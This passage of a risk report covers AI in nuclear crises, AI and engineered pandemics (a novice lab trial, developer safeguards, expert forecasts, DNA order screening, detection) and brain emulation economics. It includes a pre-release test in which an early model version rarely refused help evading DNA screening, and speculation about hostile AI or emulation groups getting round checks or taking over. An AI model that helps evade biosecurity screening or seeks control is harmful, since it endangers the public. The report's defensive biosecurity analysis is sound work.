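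Removing emotion also doesn't necessarily make a crisis safer, because the effect depends on which emotion was driving the decision. An AI adviser wouldn't panic or worry about humiliation. But Payne points out that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and the models he tested discussed nuclear strikes with little sign of horror. Rautenbach accepts that decision aids could in theory correct human biases, but notes evidence that language models tend to escalate.

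Mediation might avoid some of these problems. Two governments could each privately tell an AI system they both trusted what they would accept, and the system could look for a settlement without revealing either side's limits. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might also help states make binding commitments. That would remove one of the main reasons for preventive war, because a state with a growing lead could make a promise that its rival believed. Both ideas depend on hostile governments trusting the same system, and each government would suspect the other of tampering with it.

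Crisis forecasting requires less trust, since a government can use it alone. Keay, writing for RUSI, thinks AI is mainly useful here for mapping the ways a crisis could develop, including ones officials would not have thought of, and that judging it by its predictions misses the point. Predictions of war would include many false alarms. Suppose 1 crisis in 100 leads to war, and a system gives a warning in 90% of the crises that do and 10% of those that don't. Only about 1 warning in 12 would be correct. A diplomat can still respond to such a warning with a phone call, because an unnecessary call does almost no harm. But if a general responds by putting missiles on alert, the other side may take that as the start of an attack.

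## Engineered pandemics and the effect of AI on them

Engineered pandemics would be a risk even without AI, because many laboratories can already alter pathogens, companies ship custom DNA to customers, and accidents happen even in well-run labs. AI could make such a pandemic more likely or less deadly. Both effects come from the same abilities, since a model that researchers can use to find out why a vaccine experiment failed may also help someone find out why a harmful experiment failed.

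An attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas defenders have to find the outbreak, test countermeasures and get them to billions of people. AI speeds up the thinking involved in defense much more than the practical work. How much it helps attackers likewise depends on how much of their work is practical.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on this question comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use large language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus from its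 genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety rules but no techniques, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

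Partial progress is more informative than the number of people who finished. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with the models than without them. Combining the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

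Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits a common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people get by watching and practising rather than reading. If tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, better chatbots would make little difference.

But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task and found that much of the models' advice was wrong. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. The 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so 41% is likely too high for novices in general. Still, bad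 advice is much easier to fix than a lack of practice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

The trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices, and newer models may help more. But real attackers would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials and carry out the whole process, none of which the participants had to do. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the old result.

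### What developers found in 2026

Developers now treat their best models as biologically dangerous unless safeguards are in place. OpenAI's report on the two models it released in November 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The next level, "Critical", covers help with new kinds of weapon.

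Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It released its September 2026 model in two forms, and the one for general use has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic assumes that the underlying model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to design a new one, but this conclusion depends heavily on the judgement of a few experts.

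OpenAI's evidence about new weapons is similarly thin. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic scientists who tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and found that it struggled to combine known ideas into new threats. They deliberately used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. An expert who already had a plan could get more from the model.

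Experts have achieved more with specialised biological models. Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that such models had composed complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria but can't infect people, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The experiment shows what trained scientists can do with AI in a good laboratory, whereas the novice trial tested people without that training.

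The biosecurity group SecureBio also found a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards when it tested a model before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, running without its external filters, that rarely refused requests for help evading checks on DNA orders. Earlier models had usually refused in the same test. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every time, and versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio found no clear jump in the model's biological ability, but a developer could evidently weaken a safeguard from one model to the next without noticing.

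These findings don't contradict the trial. A "High" rating is a judgement about what a model might enable, made partly as a precaution, whereas the trial measured what novices achieved. None of the 2026 findings includes a success rate comparable to the trial's 5.2%.

The people most able to misuse AI may be experts. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, says that laboratories that run experiments for remote customers are removing the need for years of hands-on training, and thinks research with no human involvement may be possible within a decade. So far, there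 is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave estimates for the world as they expected it to be and for worlds in which AI had reached particular levels of skill. The table shows the median expert's estimates, and the last column assumes that each yearly risk stays constant.

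| Scenario | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% | 4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. But the safeguards scenario is demanding, because developers would have to keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). Major economies would have to make suppliers screen both customers and orders. The experts estimated the risk with all these measures in place, so the 0.4% figure doesn't show how much any single measure would achieve.

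The 1.5% estimate is harder to use. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had risen fivefold before the study came out. It seems more likely that they overestimated what a high test score meant in practice. The novice trial supports this reading, because its participants had o3 and similar models and still mostly failed.

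A second survey asked people to predict the trial's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median respondent expected 27% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks, five times the actual rate. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters expected 16%. After seeing the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimated probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

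Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if a future trial found a 25% success rate with language models and 5% without. The median forecast of the risk of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double the risk, presumably because most people who could cause an outbreak don't want to, and because the forecasts include laboratory accidents. The respondents expected only 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low if bad advice was a major reason novices failed in 2025.

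For planning, 0.2% to 0.3% a year is a reasonable central range for outbreaks of this size, with 1.5% as a pessimistic case to test. Answers varied widely around the median. In the second survey, the middle half of first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. These rates aren't a substitute for the much lower estimates of extinction risk, because an outbreak could kill more than 100,000 people and still be far less deadly than COVID-19.

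### Screening DNA orders

Most people who wanted to build a pathogen would need to buy some of its genetic material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these orders as one of the few points where a supplier can stop a digital design from becoming a physical danger. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with lists of dangerous sequences and checks the customer, then ships, delays or refuses it. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make this screening compulsory.

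AI can speed up the comparison, and it may help software recognise dangerous sequences that aren't on any list, which matters because AI can also design unfamiliar sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues reported that, in computer tests, existing software missed some AI-redesigned toxins, but after an update it caught about 97% of the ones most likely to work. No one has measured how many attacks screening has prevented, because no one knows how many people have tried.

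Law and enforcement move much more slowly. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, and it won't take full effect until October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use government-tested screening software, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Benchtop machines that make DNA must refuse jobs the software hasn't approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

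Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. This is a serious gap because terrorists are unlikely to rely on federal research funding. Two bipartisan bills could close it, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier that sells in the United States.

Even that law would leave out suppliers with no American business. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and suggests adding screening to the US–China talks on AI. Screening would place almost no burden on AI developers and wouldn't require either government to give up an advantage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States opened its market only to suppliers that screened, foreign companies would have a commercial reason to adopt the same rules without a treaty.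 That could work well for large exporters, but less well for small suppliers with only local customers.

### Detection, vaccines and clean air

Early detection saves lives because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak a week earlier means about one-fifth as many people have been infected when the response begins. Laboratories can now read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or a nasal swab, and AI could pick out unfamiliar or artificial sequences. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, though this is the company's own claim and not an independent measurement.

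Someone still has to collect the samples, pay for the sequencing and act on the warning. In 2020, acting was the slowest part. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, yet many governments did little until March. A better detector would have warned them only days earlier, which would not have made up for the weeks they wasted.

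Vaccine design was even less of an obstacle. Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine by 13 January, two days after the genome was published. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the genome. If AI had done the design work instantly, it would have saved two of those days. Most of the rest went on trials and preparing to manufacture at scale. The largest trials had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease naturally, which AI could not have sped up.

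That calculation probably understates what AI can contribute. Moderna could move so fast because researchers had already spent years on related viruses, and an engineered pathogen might resemble nothing they had studied. AI could shorten that preparatory research, and RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) predicts that it will speed up the discovery of treatments more generally. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is too new to have results, is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse. The government is giving it £100 million, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

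Distribution would remain slow even with an excellent vaccine. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Keeping factories ready between pandemics would speed up distribution more than another improvement in vaccine design.

Cleaner indoor air could protect people before a vaccine exists. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps remove airborne pathogens whether or not anyone has identified them, so they should work against newly engineered pathogens as well as known ones. A 2021 study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Gettings et al.) found 39% fewer COVID-19 cases in Georgia elementary schools that had improved their ventilation, though some of the difference may have come from other precautions in the same schools. Eadie and colleagues (2022)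 used far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, to cut airborne bacteria by about 98% in a room-sized test chamber. The effect on actual infections in an occupied office could be much smaller.

AI does little to speed up the work of disinfecting indoor air. It might help engineers design cheaper lamps or adjust the airflow in a building, but someone still has to pay for the equipment, install it in millions of rooms and maintain it. Building owners bear that cost while most of the benefit goes to other people, so adoption will probably depend on regulation or subsidies. Planners should start this work early because they can't count on later AI to do it.

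### Why these defences also reduce AI risk

A hostile AI system, or a person using AI to do mass harm, needs some physical way to hurt people. A pathogen is unusually attractive because it needs no army and little industry, spreads on its own, and leaves computers and power stations intact. Protection against pandemics makes pathogens less effective as weapons, whatever the attacker's motive.

Screening DNA orders and filtering air also work when AI safeguards fail. A developer can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but can't control a model that someone else has released for anyone to download and modify. ChinaTalk makes this point about China, where more developers publish their models openly. A DNA supplier that refuses an order stops the customer regardless of which model gave the advice, and an air filter works even if the supplier fills the order.

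How much biological defence reduces AI risk depends on whether attackers could switch to other methods. Suppose total AI risk is 10%, and attacks with pathogens account for 2 percentage points of it. Defences that stopped three-quarters of those attacks would lower the total to 8.5%. If half of the attackers they stopped then succeeded by other means, the total would fall only to 9.25%. These invented numbers illustrate why biological defence can't replace work on AI safety.

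A small terrorist group that had spent years on one pathogen would find it hard to switch. A superintelligence would presumably have many more options, including persuading or paying people to get round the checks. It might also have a reason not to start a pandemic, at least while it relied on human workers to keep its power supply running. The defences are therefore most valuable against human attackers and AI systems not far above human ability, and such systems will arrive before more capable ones.

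The benefit of pandemic defences counts under both pandemics and AI. In the earlier example of avoiding double-counting, engineered pandemics carried a 3% risk, with 2 percentage points counted under pandemics and 1 point, from further AI progress, counted under AI. Defences that halved the risk would save 1 point under pandemics and half a point under AI. A planner who looked only at AI would count a third of the value and might turn down a good investment.

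### AI governance during a severe pandemic

COVID-19 suggests that a severe pandemic could delay international negotiations over AI by a year or more. Governments postponed the 2020 UN climate summit by a year, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, due in April 2020, did not take place until August 2022. Negotiations over an AI treaty could have slipped as far, and two years is a long time in AI development. The pandemic seems to have disrupted domestic lawmaking less. For example, the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, during the pandemic.

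COVID-19 also damaged relations between the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI. Each blamed the other for the outbreak, and in 2020 the Trump administration began withdrawing from the World Health Organization, which it accused of deferring to Beijing. A pandemic that looked engineered would provoke much more suspicion. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has warned that investigators are still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for a biological attack, and that AI might design biological agents that existing methods cannot trace. If each government suspected the other, their AI dialogue would be unlikely to survive, although the channel for reporting AI incidents would be even more useful.

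The emergency might also weaken safeguards on AI. Governments would want to use the best models to develop vaccines immediately, and officials would be under pressure to relax the restrictions that stop models from helping with dangerous biology, because these also obstruct some legitimate research. With many staff ill, companies and public agencies might hand work to AI systems they had barely tested. It would be sensible to decide in advance which researchers should get access to less restricted models in an emergency, and who can approve it.

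COVID-19 offers little support for some people's hope that a disaster involving AI would shock governments into regulating it. Governments can act fast in an emergency, as they did when they paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, but prevention took far longer. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. A pandemic clearly traced to an AI model might produce a faster response because the public would have an obvious target, but rules written in anger could also ban useful research and miss the main danger.

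All of this evidence comes from COVID-19, which was mild compared with the engineered pandemics considered here. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be about fifty times as deadly. Institutions that coped with COVID-19 by moving meetings online might not function at all if power workers and food suppliers stopped turning up. AI development might stop too, in which case neglecting AI governance would do less harm. A pandemic only somewhat worse than COVID-19 may be more worrying for AI governance, because it would disable much of government while leaving the data centres running.

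## Whole brain emulation, labour disruption and its other dangers

Whole brain emulation is much further off than an engineered pandemic, but it could do great harm without anyone intending it, because employers could copy emulated workers instead of hiring people. Emulating a brain requires scanning it, interpreting the scan, and running the result on a computer. Laboratories can now scan small brains well, but interpreting the scans is much harder, and nobody has yet emulated even a worm.

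### A wiring map is not an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any method, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory only if the original brain did.

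A connectome, or wiring map, lists a brain's neurons and the connections between them, called synapses. It doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, how each neuron responds, or how either changes with learning.

A brain's wiring does not fully predict its activity, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986. Almost four decades later, one of the best models, BAAIWorm, included 136 of the neurons and reproduced one behaviour, a zigzag crawl. When another team activated neurons one at a time and watched how others responded, the signals often did not follow the routes the wiring suggested, because some chemical messages travel outside synapses.

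### Scanning

To map a brain, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes.

In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. A 2024 map of a female's brain has about 140,000, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Checking the male map by hand took 44 person-years, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. At that rate, checking a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 18,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace.

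Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, extrapolates from three tiny animals to show the cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map down to $86 billion.

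### Interpreting the scan

Researchers can learn what a connection does by recording a living brain, or by switching neurons on and off and watching what changes. No one has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once, the share Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain". Recordings of zebrafish larvae come closest, at about 80%, but they are usually too slow to catch individual signals.

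Physical limits will probably prevent such recordings in any mammal for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore depend on working out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry alone. Researchers would have to learn how to do this in small animals, where they can check their predictions against recordings, and then apply the same rules to a human scan. No one knows whether this will work. The zebrafish larva may provide the best early test, because the map now under construction will combine its wiring with its neurons' molecular types and activity, according to the Portuguese-language report *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

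Emulating even the worm would take far more data. One set of models trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending the forecasts to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Running the model

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The largest AI chips in 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so a handful would be enough. If each human neuron needed as much memory as a mouse neuron, a model of a human brain would need 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. Moving signals between chips fast enough might be harder than doing the arithmetic, and a model with more biological detail would need more memory, arithmetic and communication between chips.

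| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest share recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, several individuals | About half | Crawl and follow a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 with nerve cord | Complete, checked by hand | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Scanned, checking under way | About 80%, slowly | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
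| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Imitate pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Test whether computers can handle the size |

### Claims about uploaded flies

In March 2026, a start-up called Eon Systems said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a simulated body. The brain model had about 125,000 neurons and came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu, a senior scientist at Eon who also co-wrote the 2025 report. Another laboratory had built the simulated body, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Eon's contribution was connecting the two, but it hadn't released that part, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, so outsiders couldn't check it. Eon also planned to emulate a mouse within two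 years, which looks unrealistic because 99.8% of the mouse brain has yet to be mapped at this level of detail.

After the male map came out, hobbyists connected it to video games. A graduate student, with help from GPT-6 Astra, had it flying in Minecraft within two days. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the projects with public code didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that the fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

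Real emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, but emulating mice or humans would require enormous investment. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, so a large new funder could change the pace considerably.

### Why copying would lower wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if emulations, which he called uploads, arrived while ordinary software still couldn't match human intelligence. He imagined someone offering to copy an emulated contract lawyer. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and start work immediately, without paying for a childhood or law school. She has reason to keep agreeing to more copies as long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she would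 accept for a copy.

Most emulated lawyers might refuse to work for low wages, but copies of a few willing ones could supply the whole market. Wages would then fall to roughly the lowest amount that any of them would accept. There would be more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the previous ones would be out of work.

In an illustrative example, running an emulation costs $100 an hour at first, and the cost halves every two years. After *t* years the hourly cost is

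100 × (1/2)^(*t*/2).

Human lawyers earn $50 an hour, and the emulations are equally good at the work.

| Year | Cost of an emulation per hour | Most a human can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $50 |
| 2 | $50 | $50 |
| 4 | $25 | $25 |
| 6 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 8 | $6.25 | $6.25 |

Wages don't change for two years, which might persuade people that the technology is harmless, but six years later the lawyers' pay has fallen by seven-eighths.

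The table's starting price of $100 an hour is low. If a human brain model needed 4,500 to 9,000 chips and each rented for $3 an hour (an assumed price), it would cost $13,500 to $27,000 an hour. The price would have to halve seven or eight times to reach $100, which would take about 15 years. But if emulation first became possible in year eight of the table, employers could hire at $6.25 an hour from the start, and wages could collapse as fast as companies could buy computers. Hanson used this reasoning to argue against delaying emulation, since computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held it back.

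### Who would gain and who would lose

The losers would be people who live on wages from work an emulation can do. Office workers would probably suffer before cleaners, because early emulations would lack good bodies. The winners would include the owners of computers, the investors who lend to emulations, and everyone who buys the cheaper services. Emulations who make many copies would each be poor, but Hanson thought they would accept this, as parents accept the cost of children.

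He also argued that almost everyone could end up better off, because total wealth would grow. That would depend on who owned the capital. Suppose, again with invented figures, that wages fall by seven-eighths and income from capital quadruples. Someone who earned $60,000 in wages and owned no capital would be left with $7,500. A colleague with the same wages and another $20,000 a year from investments would go from $80,000 to $87,500. Someone with those wages would need $17,500 a year from investments to break even, and most people who work for a living have far less.

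Hanson wanted people to diversify their wealth before the change came, for example by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares in investment funds. If politicians had to step in, he preferred that they tax emulations and give the proceeds to those who had lost out, rather than ban emulations. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might provoke emulations to revolt. A tax on computing hardware or land might raise the money with less resentment, though emulations would still pay part of it through higher running costs.

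### Economic objections

Economists usually expect new workers to create new demand, which is one reason immigration has little effect on average wages. Immigrants, though, arrive in limited numbers, and their homes and food cost about as much as everyone else's. Emulations would also create demand, but they could multiply whenever the wage rose above their running cost, so the extra demand would mostly produce more emulations rather than higher wages.

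Comparative advantage offers human workers a little more protection. Even if emulations did everything better, people could in theory always find work at whatever they were least bad at, but the wage might be too low to live on.

A stronger objection is that running costs might not fall as smoothly as the table shows. Billions of new emulations would need chips and electricity, and their demand would push up the price of both. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described copying as continuing until rising computing prices met falling wages. The two might meet at $20 and stay there for years while factories caught up. The same bottleneck makes it hard to believe the claim in *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book on a world of emulations, that the economy might double every few weeks, because someone would have to build mines, power stations and chip factories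 at that speed.

Sellers could also keep wages up by limiting copies. Software companies charge far more than the cost of another download, and a family of copies with a rare skill could do the same. This would work for unusual talents, but a thousand competent accountants would struggle to maintain a cartel. Some customers would also pay extra for a human teacher or nurse, but the number of those jobs is limited.

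Writing for Econlib in 2016, Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan granted the technology but still found the reasoning in *The Age of Em* too loose. The basic wage argument holds up better than the book's detailed predictions because it requires little beyond good emulations, a few people willing to be copied, and no effective limit on copying. Its most doubtful condition is Hanson's assumption, stated openly in 1994, that AI would turn out to be hard.

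### Groups of copies with shared aims

Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Ordinary workers get tired and distracted, but an employer of emulations could save a worker's state when she is most alert, run a new copy from it for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.

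Rest alone could account for much of that gain. If an emulation worked eight hours a day and its computer ran all day, each hour of work would cost as much as three hours of computing. In the wage example, emulations that needed rest would take more than five years to undercut a $50 lawyer, compared with two years for those willing to be deleted. Once wages were close to running costs, emulations that refused deletion couldn't pay for their own computing.

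Some people might agree to be deleted. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Agreeing to be deleted every hour is much harder than endorsing that view in a survey, but here too a few willing people would be enough.

A superorganism could be very dangerous in a war. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. A 90% chance of death would horrify ordinary people, but a superorganism might treat the losses as a large equipment failure and restore the missing members from storage. Nuclear deterrence would then be much weaker. This assumes that the attacker could rebuild its computers, which would be difficult if the retaliation had also destroyed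 its chip factories and power stations.

Copies with identical, tested loyalties could also staff a police force with one officer for every resident. Shulman pointed out that such a force could protect a democratic constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Two hostile governments could use joint teams of copies to inspect each other's weapons, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they remembered no secrets. This would solve a problem in arms control, but both sides would first have to trust the computers running the copies.

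Hanson was less worried about a takeover. He compared emulations with short people, who could kill all the tall people but don't, partly because each would fear being in the next group of victims. He advised letting emulations live, trade and work among everyone else. This advice is sensible for a varied population of emulations but works less well against a superorganism, whose members have no reason to fear each other.

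### Theft, coercion and conflict

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that much of the danger depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that power is easy to steal.

Theft would be very tempting if wages fell to the cost of running an emulation. An operator who sells an hour of emulated labour for $6.25 and pays $6.25 to run it makes no profit, while a thief who runs the same worker on stolen machines keeps the full $6.25. A government could steal a large workforce of emulated engineers in the same way, and its rivals might see an intrusion into their data centres as an act of war.

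The emulations themselves would also be worth stealing. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulation might torture millions of copies into slave labour. Torture would leave no physical evidence, and an interrogator who failed could restore the victim and try something else. A spy agency could steal a copy of an official and question it thousands of times without the original suspecting anything.

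Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This agrees with Hanson's case against delay. Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more emulations exist at the start. Presumably a larger starting group would make it harder for a few early copies to take over whole professions. They also favoured open research, but only if computers can be made secure, since publishing everything might otherwise make emulation more dangerous.

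### The moral standing of emulations

An accurate emulation of a person would act as if it had feelings, and many people would believe that it did. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regarded the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy, which says roughly that researchers should treat a virtual mouse as they would have to treat the real one. The principle is cautious and easy to follow while emulations are rare. Mineault is confident that today's virtual flies aren't conscious, and the biology they lack gives him good reason to be, but the question will get harder as the models improve.

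Developing a good emulation could involve suffering. Hanson expected most early attempts to go mad or become suicidal because of errors in details such as the hormones that regulate emotion. A laboratory might run thousands of these damaged minds before it got one right.

Deleting emulations may also do serious harm. If an office with 1,000 desks used a fresh copy for each one-hour task, it would create and delete 8,000 emulated people in an eight-hour day, or about two million in a working year. If each deletion is a death, one office's yearly death toll would rival a major war's. Hanson expected successful emulations to see deletion as more like forgetting an hour, and if they are right, little has gone wrong. A society could build its whole economy on this practice before settling which view is right.

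Giving emulations full rights would create a different problem. If every copy could vote, a rich emulation could win an election by buying hardware to run more copies of itself. *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes similar legal puzzles, such as who counts as the same person when several copies run in parallel. Giving votes to families of copies might work better than giving them to individuals, though members of a family might come to disagree.

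### How AI progress changes the picture

Emulations would affect workers in much the same way as AI that could do their jobs. This report still counts them as a non-AI risk because neuroscientists could keep scanning and modelling brains even if AI progress stopped today.

However, AI is already making emulation easier. For the male fly map, one model filled the small gaps between slices of tissue and another traced the neurons, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing methods have cut important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more. AI compression can shrink some image data by up to 128 times, which would reduce the exabyte of data for a mouse brain to about 8 petabytes. These advances help most with mapping, but the main shortage is experimental data, especially recordings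 from living animals, and AI can't speed up the growth of animals such as zebrafish. It could choose better experiments and run more of them through automated laboratories, so a large speed-up is possible, but nobody has shown one yet.

Emulation research might also speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that researchers must produce partial emulations before a whole one, and that AI developers could use the partial ones.

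AI could also make emulated workers pointless. Employers will use whichever worker is cheapest, so the most a person can charge for a job is the lowest of

the current wage, the cost of an emulation, and the cost of an AI system that does the job equally well.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on LessWrong, considers emulations unlikely to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. That seems right, because brains didn't evolve to run on chips, and an emulation has to reproduce all the biology that matters, whether or not the job needs it. Language models already do a good deal of office work, while the best worm model crawls in zigzags. An emulation that costs $6.25 an hour would have no effect on wages if an AI could do the same work for $2. A planner who has already accounted for mass unemployment from AI should therefore add very little for emulation.

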